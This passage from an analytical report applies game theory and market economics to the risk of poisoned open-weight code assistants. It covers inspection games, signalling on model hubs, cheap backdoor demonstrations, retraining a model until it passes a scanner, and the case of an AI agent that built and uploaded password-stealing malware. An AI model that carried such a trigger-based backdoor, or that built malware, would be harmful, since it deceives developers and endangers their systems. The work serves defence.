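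The simple game also assumes that review never raises false alarms. Avenhaus adds false alarms, which hurt both the inspector and the inspected party, and finds that the rate of cheating then depends on how often they occur. If review in the code example wrongly accuses an honest model one time in ten, and each false accusation lowers the developer's payoff by 5, the poisoning rate rises from 2% to about 3%, because developers have another reason not to review.

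Review also catches ordinary bugs, which benefits the developer even when nothing has been planted. If those finds are worth 0.6 per review, the net cost of review falls from 1 to 0.4 and poisoning falls to 0.8%. If they are worth more than 1, developers review everything just to find bugs, and at *d* = 0.5 no provider in this example gains from poisoning. This may be the best reason for optimism in the game, but it depends on review of ordinary quality also catching deliberate, well-hidden harm.

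### Who sees what, and how many are watching

Treating the two choices as simultaneous is reasonable for published weights. That assumption would fail if developers could commit publicly to a review rate, which Avenhaus and his co-authors call leadership, or if the attacker could see a review coming.

Ticket inspection in Munich is an example of the second kind of failure. Avenhaus's model predicts that at equilibrium the fines exactly pay for the inspectors, but the city's treasurer complained that they covered only about half the cost. Avenhaus suggests this is partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognise the inspectors before the inspectors reach them. A poisoned agent that could tell whether a person was going to read its work would have the same advantage.

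The assumption of a single developer does more damage. Many developers download the same model, and if one of them exposes it the others benefit. Suppose that ten developers use a model, that the provider gains 10 from each, that the penalty is still a single 40, and that one catch stops the whole attack in time. All ten review at the same rate *r*. Poisoning breaks even when the chance that nobody catches it is 40/140:

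(1 − *rd*)^10 = 40/140

With *d* = 0.5 this gives a review rate of about 24%. A developer's own review now makes a difference only if the other nine have all missed the attack, so the developer is indifferent when

*c* = *q*·*d*·*L*·(1 − *rd*)^9

The last factor is about 0.32, so the poisoning rate is 6.2%. This is roughly three times the rate with one developer, because each of the ten developers relies partly on the others.

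The penalty paradox also disappears. If the penalty rises to 90, each developer reviews about 14% of the code and poisoning falls to 3.9%. When the others review less, a developer's own review is more likely to catch an attack that everyone else missed, so it is worth doing at a lower rate of poisoning. For a model with thousands of users, penalties may therefore deter poisoning better than they do in the two-player game. This optimistically assumes that one catch protects everybody. In practice, some users would suffer the attack before a warning reached them.

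### A backdoor game solved by computer

*Strategic safeguarding* (Kallas, Le Roux and colleagues, 2024) gives an equilibrium for backdoors in image recognition, using a small network that reads handwritten digits. The attacker is an outsider who tampers with some of the training images so that the network reads any digit as a three when a faint pattern covers it. The defender estimates the pattern and subtracts it from incoming images. Since the defender can't tell which images carry the pattern, the subtraction also damages harmless ones.

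The attacker's payoff is the attack success rate after this cleaning if the network's accuracy stays above 90%. Otherwise, the defender rejects the network and the attacker gets nothing. The defender's payoff is the attacker's with the sign reversed, so the game is zero-sum. Kallas and colleagues trained networks under many combinations of strategies, recorded the payoffs in a large table, and found the equilibrium using linear programming, a standard method for zero-sum games.

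The analysis covers three settings, each giving the players more control than the last. For each setting, it includes two patterns and then a case in which the defender mistakes one for the other.

| Setting | Attacker chooses | Defender chooses | Attacker's payoff at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum control | Strength of the pattern in training and in use | Strength of the cleaning | 0 to 0.117 |
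| Intermediate control | Also the share of training threes to tamper with | Strength of the cleaning | 0.106 to 0.119 |
| Maximum control | Same as under intermediate control | Also the share of images to clean | 0.064 to 0.097 |

Kallas and colleagues print the non-zero values with a minus sign, but the attacker's payoff can't be negative under their definition. The highest values in the intermediate and minimum settings occurred when the defender had the wrong pattern.

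These payoffs are so low that the backdoor may barely have worked. About one handwritten digit in ten is a three, and at equilibrium the networks labelled roughly 10% of the harmless images as threes. The reported success rate averages that figure with the rate on tampered images, which was usually only a little higher. An attacker with no backdoor would therefore probably also get a payoff of about 0.10.

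Kallas and colleagues found that neither side does best by always using its full strength. In one version with minimum control, where the attacker had tampered with half of the training images of threes, the attacker used a pattern close to the weakest available 91% of the time and the strongest one only 7% of the time. The defender cleaned lightly 72% of the time and at full strength 27% of the time. A strong pattern has more effect on what the network learns but is easier for the defender to estimate and remove, while strong cleaning damages good images as well as bad ones.

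With maximum control, the defender always cleaned at full strength but cleaned only some of the images. Averaged over its mixed strategy, it cleaned about 67% of images against one pattern and 29% against the other. This resembles a developer who reviews only some code but does so thoroughly, although the defender holds back to avoid damaging good images rather than to save a reviewer's time.

The attacker's dilemma should carry over to code. A provider that makes harmful behaviour more frequent or more destructive gains more from each model but also gives reviewers more to notice, so a restrained attack can be better. Mixed strategies should also carry over, because an attacker can predict what will go unread if developers review code in a fixed pattern.

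The numerical results for digit classifiers should not carry over to code assistants. Nobody can clean a program by subtracting an estimated pattern from it, and a code assistant can do harm in far more ways than misclassifying a digit. The attacker in the digit game is also an outsider who, unlike a provider, has no honest income to lose.

The zero-sum payoff is the largest obstacle. Kallas and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the cost of defence and cases in which both sides lose. In the inspection game with the values above, the provider gains 10 and the developer loses 100 if an attack goes undetected, while a caught attack leaves the provider 40 worse off and the developer no better off. The zero-sum version also gives a defender the same payoff, zero, for discarding the network as for ending up with a safe and accurate one, but a developer who rejects an honest code assistant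 gives up *b*.

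## Which models get downloaded when harmful ones look the same?

The inspection game starts when a developer already has a model, and it assumes that any provider would poison its model if it stood to gain. When a developer is still choosing a model, the concern is often the few providers who would always plant harmful code and whose models look like everyone else's. The developer then has to consider π, the prior probability that a provider is malicious.

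### When a download is worth the risk

Suppose that malicious providers always poison their models and that nobody reviews the code. A developer who adopts a model gains *b* and loses *L* with probability π, while one who stays away gets nothing. Adopting is worthwhile when

*b* > π*L*

With invented values of *b* = 10 and *L* = 100, a developer should accept a stranger's model if the chance of malice is below 10%.

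The relevant benefit is the gain over the developer's next best option. If an established company's model offers a benefit of 8 at negligible risk, the stranger's model adds only 2, and the developer should switch only if π is below 2%. The loss also varies by developer. A bank that stands to lose 10,000 should refuse the same model unless π is below 0.1%, while someone writing a throwaway script can accept a much higher π.

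Reviewing code makes it reasonable for a developer to use riskier models. If the effort of review subtracts 1 from the developer's payoff and review catches half of the harmful code, the developer gets 9 − 50π on average with review and 10 − 100π without it. The developer should accept code unread when π is below 2%, review it when π is between 2% and 18%, and refuse the model when π is above 18%.

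The right π also depends on which models the developer is choosing from. Malicious providers may be very rare among the two million models on the largest hub but common among unofficial copies of a model that came out last week.

### How bad models can drive out good ones

Adverse selection is the harm a market suffers when buyers cannot tell good products from bad before choosing. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained it with used cars, since sellers know a car's faults and buyers don't. In his example, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every car should be sold. But at a price *p*, only owners whose cars are worth less than *p* to them will sell. The average quality on offer is then *p*/2, which is worth only 0.75*p* to a buyer, so nobody buys.

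Most models on a hub are free, so distrust can't lower their price. But honest providers usually want users, and the reputation or paid work that users bring. If developers grow wary of unknown providers, the honest ones among them lose users and may stop publishing.

In an invented example, a hub has 1,000 models from unknown providers, 50 of them poisoned. Every developer would lose 100 from an attack, and developers' benefits from using a model are spread evenly from 0 to 20. The share of developers that an honest provider must attract to make publishing worthwhile varies by provider, spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

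At first π is 5%, so the quarter of developers with benefits below 5 stay away. A quarter of the honest providers then withdraw, which raises π to 6.6% and puts off more developers. The process stops when about 59% of developers and honest providers remain and 8.2% of the models are poisoned. If there were 60 poisoned models at the start instead of 50, the process would continue until no honest providers were left and nobody downloaded anything.

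The tipping point is this sharp only because the spreads are even. The example still illustrates Akerlof's point that dishonesty harms its victims and also destroys honest business that would have benefited both sides.

Nothing like this has happened to model hubs. The share of Hugging Face downloads going to independent developers' models has grown, which suggests that the developers downloading them either think malicious providers are rare or don't think about them much.

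A poisoned model is also harder to detect through use than a bad car. Akerlof's car owners learn what they have bought by driving it, but a developer whose requests never contain the trigger could use a poisoned model for years and recommend it to colleagues. Distrust would then spread more slowly than it should, which could delay both any market collapse and any correction.

*Machine Learning Model Trading with Verification under Information Asymmetry* finds that sellers in its model cheat less when buyers' tests are cheaper or more accurate, and that both sides can end up better off. Such tests may help with ordinary quality problems, but a backdoored model could pass them because they measure how often a model meets the buyer's criteria on a sample of the buyer's own data.

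### What makes a signal believable

An honest provider can try to stand out by sending a signal, an observable action it chooses to take. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows when signals are informative, using education as an example. Less able workers produce 1 and more able workers produce 2, but an employer can't tell them apart. Reaching education level *y* costs a less able worker *y* and a more able worker *y*/2. Education doesn't make either type more productive.

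Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with education of at least *y*\* and 1 to everyone else. A less able worker who met the requirement would end up with 2 − *y*\*, which is worse than 1 if *y*\* is above 1. A more able worker would end up with 2 − *y*\*/2, which is better than 1 if *y*\* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers correctly, even though the education is useless to the employer.

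This is a separating equilibrium, in which different types send different signals, so the receiver can tell them apart. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same signal, so the receiver learns nothing about who sent it. If education cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice, and the employer could not tell them apart by their education.

The equivalent condition for code assistants is that a signal must cost a malicious provider more than it costs an honest one, assuming the malicious provider gains at least as much from being trusted. A small difference may not be enough, since the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) states that the costs must differ "sufficiently".

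Suppose being trusted adds 3 to an honest provider's payoff and 10 to a malicious one's. If sending a signal subtracts 2 and 4 respectively, the malicious provider still gains 6 by sending it, so the signal doesn't separate them. To separate them, the signal must subtract less than 3 from the honest provider's payoff and more than 10 from the malicious one's. If it subtracts more than 3 from the honest provider's payoff, honest providers won't send it, and developers must again judge every provider by π.

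Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, applies similar reasoning to AI agents that advertise their skills to one another. Agents lose nothing by claiming a skill, so reliable and unreliable ones make identical claims. Mittal's condition for separating them is that an agent must lose more by keeping up a false claim than it gains. His agents are mostly overconfident rather than malicious, but the condition doesn't depend on motive.

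AI may be making some old signals less informative. A careful model card, the document that describes a model and its uses, once took some effort to write. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models senders who differ in ability and can use AI to improve their work. It finds that AI can make imitation easy enough for high- and low-ability senders to produce work of the same quality, though by different methods and with different amounts of effort. The receiver then has to rely on the prior probability of each type. A developer would likewise learn little from a well-written model card if a malicious provider could generate one in a minute.

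### Benchmark scores

Developers often choose models by their scores on standard tests, called benchmarks. A high score is hard to earn honestly, but poisoning the model makes it only a little harder. Tran and colleagues and Syros and colleagues found that a poisoned model can keep most of its score or even improve on it. Honest and malicious providers can therefore both show good scores, so developers can learn about a model's ability from its score but very little about its safety.

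An attacker can also use a higher benchmark score to attract developers. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, studied an attacker who supplies training data rather than a finished model. The developer trains on the data because it raises a benchmark score, but it also plants a backdoor. In some versions, the attacker also controls the benchmark, or developers train on its test questions.

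The study covered three language tasks, two small models and five versions of the attack. Benchmark scores rose in all 30 combinations, and the attack success rate on new requests was between 82.33% and 100%. The most worrying version poisoned only the training data and left the benchmark untouched, so a developer would see a real improvement. With this version, scores rose by 2.28 to 37.26 percentage points, and the attack success rate was at least 91.67%.

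These gains may overstate how attractive the data would be. For two of the three tasks, Wu and colleagues compared the trained model with the same model before any extra training. Honest data might have raised the score just as much, in which case a developer choosing between datasets would have no reason to prefer the poisoned one. The researchers also didn't test whether developers would adopt the data, and they ran each combination only once. None of the tasks involved writing code. With preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, the attack success rate never exceeded 30%.

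The attacker here is an outsider, so the company that publishes the resulting model may be honest and still distribute a backdoor. Testing the company's intentions would not reveal the backdoor.

### Downloads and likes

A large number of downloads is not reliable evidence that a model is safe. Some of the downloads may not come from real users, and real users may not notice harmful code.

Stars are a similar measure on GitHub, the main site for sharing source code. Users give them to projects they like, but merchants also sell them in batches, usually of 50 or 100. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2026), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched five and a half years of records for accounts that did almost nothing except give a star, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects at about the same time. They identified 18,617 projects that had probably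 run fake-star campaigns. In July 2024, these made up 16.66% of projects that received at least 50 stars that month. GitHub had already deleted about 90% of the suspect projects, and the names of the deleted ones suggest that most were malware posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency tools.

Buying stars did not reliably bring real users, though. Only 78 of the projects reached GitHub's trending page in the partial records that He and colleagues could check, and the added attention lasted less than two months. That may be long enough for malware that steals passwords on the day someone installs it, but a poisoned code assistant might need months of use before a user makes a request that triggers it.

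In May 2026, a fake model reached the top of the trending list on Hugging Face. In late April, OpenAI had released Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal information from text (The Hacker News, 2026). Somebody then published a repository named "Open-OSS/privacy-filter" with a nearly identical model card. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. The security company considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two patterns that looked automatically generated.

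The repository carried ordinary malware and no poisoned weights. Users who followed its instructions ran a script that installed a program to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers. The case shows that an unknown provider can copy a famous company's description and apparently fake popularity, but it is not evidence that anyone has released a poisoned code assistant. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it, but nobody has established how many of the 244,000 downloads were by real people.

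Download counts that can be inflated are a poor signal by Spence's standard because a malicious provider can obtain them at least as cheaply as an honest one. A malicious provider can pay for fake accounts instead of building something that people want, as an honest provider has to. Developers who rank models by downloads might even favour malicious providers, who are more willing to cheat.

### Identity, open data and reproducible training

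A known legal identity comes closer to meeting the condition. An honest company loses almost nothing by publishing under its real name, but a malicious one risks lawsuits, prosecution and the loss of its other business. Akerlof made a similar point about brand names, which let disappointed customers retaliate by buying less in future.

A malicious provider will use its real name if the trust it gains is worth more than the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. If trust is worth 10 and the chance of being caught is 20%, a penalty of 40 gives an expected penalty of 8, so the provider still uses its real name. A penalty of 90 raises the expected penalty to 18, and only honest providers use their real names. Raising the penalty can therefore deter malicious providers from using their real names, although it left the poisoning rate unchanged in the basic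 inspection game.

A name means much less if a government protects the provider, since the expected penalty may then be close to zero. The identity must also be real. The fake Privacy Filter only used a name that resembled a trustworthy one, which took very little effort.

Open training data guarantees little unless someone can check that it produced the published weights, because a malicious provider can publish a clean dataset and train on a different one. Without that check, claiming open data is no harder for a dishonest provider than for an honest one. Publishing may even be harder for the honest provider if its real data contains trade secrets or material it has no right to share.

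Even genuine data may not reveal the problem. Wu and colleagues tested a filter that flags unnatural text. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one dataset and none in the other two. The poisoned text looked more natural than the clean text, so a filter that flags unusually natural text might work better, at least until attackers adapted to it.

A developer can't infer much from a provider's decision to keep its training data closed. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard economic argument for why sellers disclose. If disclosure is free and buyers can verify it, the best sellers disclose, the next best follow to avoid being grouped with the rest, and eventually only the worst stay silent. Mozilla's survey of open releases shows that this hasn't happened with training data.

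Reproducible training would let outsiders check that a model was trained on the published data. The provider publishes the data, the code and every setting, and an independent group repeats the training and compares the weights. A provider that secretly added poisoned data could not pass an exact comparison, however much it spent. To pass, it would have to include the poison in the public dataset, where anyone could later find it and trace it back to the provider. Of the signals considered here, this one best meets Spence's condition.

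It is also the most expensive for honest providers and the people checking them. Repeating the training of a large model can cost as much as training it the first time. Large training runs also rarely repeat exactly, so the checkers would have to tolerate small differences, which might include a backdoor. For many honest providers, the extra trust wouldn't be worth the money. Fine-tuned models are more promising because an outsider could repeat a short training run cheaply, though this would miss any backdoor already in the base model.

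Mittal suggests a less demanding kind of reproducibility, in which an independent party runs a public benchmark and signs a record that others can check by repeating the test. This would catch a provider that invented its scores, but not a poisoned model that really did score well on a benchmark that doesn't contain the trigger.

### What a scan can tell a developer

Instead of waiting for a signal, the developer can test the model. Suppose that 1% of providers are malicious, and that a scanner raises an alarm for 80% of poisoned models and 5% of honest ones. Among 10,000 models, the average results would be:

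| Scan result | Poisoned models | Honest models |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 495 |
| Clean | 20 | 9,405 |

Of the 9,425 models with a clean result, 20 are poisoned, so a clean result lowers the probability that a model is poisoned from 1% to about 0.2%. An alarm raises it to about 14%, since 80 of the 575 flagged models are poisoned. Most alarms are false because honest models are much more common. If one provider in a thousand were malicious, an alarm would raise the probability to 1.6%.

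Even this weak evidence can change the decision. With *b* = 10 and *L* = 100, the developer should adopt a model only if the probability that it is poisoned is below 10%, so they should reject one that sets off an alarm. With *b* = 15, the threshold is 15%, so they should adopt the model even after an alarm. In that case, the scan makes no difference unless it leads to a further step, such as a more careful test.

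For the developer with *b* = 10, the scan raises the average payoff from 9 to 9.225. Avoiding 80 poisoned models adds 0.72 per model scanned, and wrongly rejecting 495 honest ones subtracts 0.495. The scan is therefore worth running only if it costs less than 0.225 per model.

A second scanner would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, because alarms from both would raise the probability of poisoning to about 72%. But scanners that look for the same signs tend to make the same mistakes, so the second alarm would then add much less.

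All of this assumes that the provider hasn't used the scanner first. A malicious provider with access to the scanner can keep retraining until a model passes. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of passing, this takes five attempts on average, which would cost about $150 if each attempt cost as much as Mada's entire demonstration. Once every malicious provider does this, a model that passes has about a 1.05% chance of being poisoned. That is slightly higher than before the scan, because the scanner still rejects some honest models but no longer rejects any poisoned ones.

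### How people choose when some systems are bad

The calculations so far assume that developers use evidence correctly. Erlei and colleagues ran an experiment with 330 online participants to test how people choose among good and bad AI systems. Each participant made 30 decisions, ten each on whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right about 90% of the time, and bad ones, called lemons, about 15%. A correct answer earned 30 coins.

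Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Some participants saw no information about the systems. Others saw a test-accuracy label, which was high for every good system and for a third of the lemons. A final group of 30 participants faced nine lemons but also saw the quality of each system's training data, which let them identify the good system with certainty.

The researchers expected people working alone to be right 55% of the time, earning 16.5 coins per decision. The expected gains below are relative to those 16.5 coins and are calculated from the stated accuracies. The paper's own values for three and nine lemons differ somewhat but have the same signs. The last column combines participants who saw no information with those who saw the label.

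| Lemons out of ten | Chance that a system labelled "high accuracy" is good | Gain from delegating at random | Gain from delegating by label | Decisions delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87.5% | 3.75 | 7.69 | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | −3 | 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 25% | −9.75 | −6.38 | 33% |

Participants delegated less when there were more lemons, but they didn't adjust enough. They delegated too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common. Without labels, their estimates of the number of lemons barely improved, even though they learned after every decision whether the answer was right. Many victims of a poisoned model don't get that feedback.

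The label didn't change how often people delegated, but it helped them avoid lemons. It raised earnings per ten decisions by about 36 coins when there were three lemons and 24 when there were six. With nine lemons, the 8-coin gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

The label helped because two thirds of the lemons failed the accuracy test. A poisoned code assistant would usually pass a comparable test, since it writes good code for most requests. With six lemons, a labelled system had a 67% chance of being good. If every lemon had carried the high-accuracy label, that chance would have been 40%, the same as without a label, and delegating to a labelled system would have lost 3 coins per decision instead of gaining 3.

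Participants who could identify the good system still delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, which cost them an average of 147 coins over the experiment. Erlei and colleagues list overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI as possible reasons. Developers who already rely on code assistants may be less reluctant to delegate. But if they behave at all similarly, an honest provider that pays for convincing proof of its honesty will win fewer users than the signalling model predicts, so it will have less reason to pay for that proof.

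## When does releasing a poisoned model pay the provider?

The adoption and signalling calculations take π, the share of malicious providers, as given. But each provider chooses whether to publish an honest or a poisoned model, and that choice depends largely on whether they plan to attack once and disappear or stay in business.

### A single attack

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, give a simple formula for criminals who want money. The value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a weakness and building a way to exploit it. For a poisoned model, the cost is that of building the model and getting people to use it, so a single attack pays when

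victims × gain per victim > cost of building and spreading the model

Suppose each victim is worth $50 to the attacker. If the model costs $100, the attacker needs two victims to cover the cost. If it also takes 40 hours of work that the attacker values at $50 an hour, the cost rises to $2,100 and the attacker needs 42 victims.

Criminals have preferred popular targets because much of the cost of an attack comes before the first victim. Carlini and colleagues point out that a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. They expect AI to lower the up-front cost enough to make small targets profitable. Likewise, a poisoned model for an obscure programming language with a few hundred users would probably lose money if it cost $2,100, but might not if it cost $100.

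If a tenth of attacks fail, the attacker loses only a tenth of the revenue, so raising the attack success rate from 90% to 100% adds little. This holds only if the failures don't alert anyone.

The gain per victim may be rising too, because AI can search stolen files for whatever is worth most. Carlini and colleagues tested this on half a million emails from the energy company Enron. A conventional tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of the items it flagged were passwords. A language model found over 600, with more than 95% correct. At 2025 prices, the conventional search cost $1.50 and the language models cost $60 to $100. The researchers calculated that the extra cost was worth paying if each password was worth more than $0.40.

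The formula covers only attackers who want money. Carlini and colleagues list others who act out of curiosity or ideology, or to disrupt a service, steal trade secrets or serve a government. These attackers' gain has no market price, and one victim may be enough for them.

### What building the model costs

Mada's demonstration cost $30, and another cost a similar amount. In October 2026 the security company ProjectDiscovery poisoned a 7-billion-parameter model and ran it inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Training took about two and a half hours and cost about $8, and the total bill was under $50, according to ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned*. The attack worked in all 50 tests with the trigger, and the model behaved correctly in all 50 without it. By the calculation used for Wu and Sang's trials, the exposure rate could still be as high as 5.8%.

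A few months earlier, security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear had poisoned an open model in about an hour for under $100, according to *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026). She needed only ten training examples, and the model then regularly wrote code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands remotely. *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта* (Antipov, 2026) adds that she found larger models easier to poison than small ones.

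Planting a backdoor may not require training. In *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), AI agents planted backdoors by directly editing fewer than 0.03% of a model's weights, for under $30 in agent usage fees. The attack succeeded 93% to 100% of the time on models that moderate content and 78% to 100% on models that read text from images. None of these models were code assistants, so the method's cost and reliability for code are unknown.

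Larger models don't seem to require much more poisoned data either. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor during initial training, and that this number stayed roughly constant for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Their backdoor only made a model produce gibberish, which is easier to teach than a well-hidden security flaw. Like the 50 samples in Wu and Sang's experiments, the low number matters mainly to outside attackers.

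These prices cover only computing. They leave out the researchers' time, which was probably worth far more, and the cost of attracting users and turning access into money. A criminal who can build a poisoned model for $50 may still spend thousands of dollars on the rest. That spending could fall as AI agents take over more of the work. In November 2026 the security company JFrog found that an AI agent had built and published a fake password-stealing model on Hugging Face. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the agent ran the malware on its own machine 14 seconds after uploading it, which exposed its operator's credentials.

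### When the provider has a future to lose

A provider with an ongoing business risks more than the cost of the model, because exposure also ends its honest income. Suppose it earns *w* a month from honest business. In a month when it attacks, it earns an extra *g*, which now means the total gain from all of that month's victims, and is exposed with probability *x*. If exposed, it keeps that month's takings, pays a penalty *F* and earns nothing afterwards. Income next month counts δ times as much as income now, where δ can reflect both impatience and the chance that the business closes for another reason.

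Honest business forever is worth

*w* + δ*w* + δ²*w* + ... = *w*/(1 − δ)

If the provider attacks every month until somebody exposes it, the total value *A* satisfies

*A* = *w* + *g* − *xF* + δ(1 − *x*)*A*

The last term is there because the provider faces the same situation again next month if it has escaped exposure. Solving for *A* gives

*A* = (*w* + *g* − *xF*)/(1 − δ(1 − *x*))

Setting *A* above *w*/(1 − δ) and rearranging gives the condition for attacking to be better than honesty:

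*g* > *xF* + *w*δ*x*/(1 − δ)

With invented values of *w* = 10, *F* = 40, *x* = 0.1 and δ = 0.95, the first term is 4 and the second is 19, so the attack must gain more than 23 a month, which is over twice the provider's honest income. Most of the deterrence comes from lost business rather than the penalty.

Both terms are proportional to *x*. Exposure costs this provider 230, of which 40 is the penalty and 190 is the present value of its lost income. An attack with a 1% monthly chance of exposure therefore needs to gain only 2.3 a month, while one certain to be exposed needs to gain 230. Attacking more users tends to raise both *g* and *x*, which is one reason a provider might attack only some of them.

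The provider's patience, δ, matters at least as much. If δ is 0.99 instead of 0.95, the attack must gain more than 103 a month. If δ is 0.5, perhaps because the company is close to bankruptcy, a gain of 5 a month is enough. A provider that was trustworthy when business was good may therefore become dangerous when it is failing, even if its character and the law stay the same.

This model is an illustration built from standard repeated-game reasoning, and no published study applies it to code assistants. It assumes that exposure ends all honest income, which may overstate the loss. A provider could blame an outsider for poisoning its training data, and developers would find this hard to disprove. If the provider kept 80% of its honest income after exposure, the second term would fall from 19 to 3.8 and the threshold from 23 to 7.8.

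### Throwaway accounts, companies and states

The condition's result varies widely between providers. Throughout the table below, *x* is 0.1 and δ is 0.95, and the other values are invented.

| Provider | Monthly income lost after exposure | Penalty | Attack must gain more than, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throwaway account | 0 | 0 | 0, plus the cost of the model |
| Established company | 10 | 40 | 23 |
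| State-directed company | 2 | 0 | 3.8 |

**A throwaway account** has no honest income or reputation to lose, and a court would have trouble finding its owner, so releasing a poisoned model pays whenever the gain exceeds the model's cost. With these values, a run of attacks is worth about 6.9 times its monthly gain, so a model that costs $100 to build and spread must bring in more than $14.50 a month to be profitable. If the chance of exposure is 90% each month, that threshold rises to $90.50 a month.

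The owner of such an account can also start again. ThreatRoundup reports that the same account was back under a new name within five hours after JFrog found the AI agent's fake model. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Suppose each new model costs $100 and brings in $20 a month. One model has an expected profit of about $38, but replacing it after every exposure raises the expected profit to $110. Closing accounts limits what each one can earn, but it deters the owner only if replacements are expensive or fail quickly.

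Few developers have a reason to use models from a throwaway account. Exceptions include "abliterated" models, which somebody has altered so that they no longer refuse requests. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with that word in their names. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have had millions of downloads. Large companies rarely publish such models, so people who want one have to trust a stranger.

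**An established company** has the strongest reason to be honest. If the units in the table are millions of dollars, it would need to gain $23 million a month from attacks to justify the risk. Few companies would find enough lucrative victims to make that much, and those that did would probably draw attention.

However, a company's employees do not share its payoffs. An engineer who poisons a model for a bribe risks losing their salary and going to prison, while the company bears most of the lost business. For the engineer, the second term in the condition would therefore contain their own income rather than the company's. A good brand is thus better evidence of the company's intentions than of what everyone with access to the weights will do.

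**A state-directed company** may expect its government to replace lost income and block any prosecution. The table is based on the assumption that the government replaces 80% of that income. Access to one defence contractor could also be worth more to an intelligence service than a million stolen passwords. The cost of building the model hardly matters. Carlini and colleagues leave such attackers out of their analysis because states already have the resources they need.

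States also have something to lose. If one company's model proved to be poisoned, foreign developers might abandon every model from that country. A government that wants its AI industry to sell abroad would count this as a large penalty, even if no court imposed it. The government would also lose access to everyone it was already spying on through the model. These losses could make the threshold higher for a state than for an ordinary company.

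Most of the numbers are missing for real providers. Some companies publish their revenue, which gives a rough idea of *w*, but the gain from an attack depends on who the victims are and what the attacker wants. The chance of exposure is unknown because nobody has counted the poisoned models that went unnoticed. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* stated in July 2026 that there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in any widely used open model, so the penalty is also a guess, with no precedent for what customers and courts would do.

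That absence of known cases fits the prediction that providers with many users have too much to lose, but undetected attacks would explain it equally well.

### Why an attacker might wait

If the gain, the income and the chance of exposure stay the same every month, a provider does best to attack at once or never. Attacking for one month and then being honest is profitable under the same condition as attacking every month, so waiting only postpones the gain. A provider has a reason to wait when the gain is likely to grow or vary.

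Suppose a provider with no honest income can attack only once, because the attack is certain to expose it. Waiting a month is worthwhile if next month's gain from attacking, multiplied by the monthly discount factor δ, exceeds this month's. At δ = 0.95, the provider should wait as long as that gain is growing by more than about 5.3% a month. A poisoned model that is rapidly gaining users may therefore be harmless for now and become dangerous when its growth slows.

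Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) analyses this kind of patience. In his model, an adviser repeatedly gives information to somebody who acts on it. The adviser is either a friend, who wants the listener to succeed, or an enemy, who wants the opposite, and the listener doesn't know which. Some decisions matter more than others, so an enemy can gain by building trust with accurate advice and then lying when the stakes are high. After each decision the listener finds out whether the advice was true, so one lie reveals the enemy and ends the listener's trust.

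If good code corresponds to accurate advice and harmful code to a lie, a malicious provider should write good code until it has an opportunity worth losing its reputation for. Even a year of faultless work on unimportant projects would then be weak evidence about what the same model will do inside a bank. Suppose 10% of providers are malicious and half of those would attack visibly in the first month. After a clean month, the probability that a provider is malicious falls to 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. But if every malicious provider waits, the probability stays at 10%.

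Code assistants differ from Sobel's adviser in two ways, and both favour a malicious provider. A developer may never learn that a piece of code was harmful, so the provider might deceive the same person many times. A backdoor also lets the provider use one model to give safe code to most users and harmful code to a few, so it can build trust and exploit it at the same time.

An attack on XZ Utils, a compression library that many Linux systems depend on, shows how patient an attacker can be. Przymus and Durieux (2025) reconstructed it in *Wolves in the Repository* from code changes, emails and public discussions. The attacker joined the project in October 2021, when it had only one main maintainer. In 2022 they mostly contributed code and gained permission to change the project's code directly, and in 2023 they did most of the maintenance. They made the malicious changes only in 2024, apparently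 timing them for a release of Red Hat's version of Linux at the end of April.

The attacker stood to gain a lot, because the backdoor would have bypassed the login protection on many servers. But in late March 2024 a developer at Microsoft noticed that logins were using more processing power than usual and traced this to the backdoor. According to Przymus and Durieux, the early discovery prevented widespread exploitation. The attacker had spent almost two and a half years building trust and lost it within weeks of using it. Because XZ Utils is ordinary software, the case is evidence about attackers' patience rather than about poisoned models.

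### Stealth and persistence

Waiting carries its own risk, because a hidden weakness may stop working before the attacker uses it. Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev's *Timing of Cyber Conflict* (2014) balances this risk against the risk of exposure. Their model has two probabilities:

- stealth = the chance that the attacker can use the weakness again after using it now;
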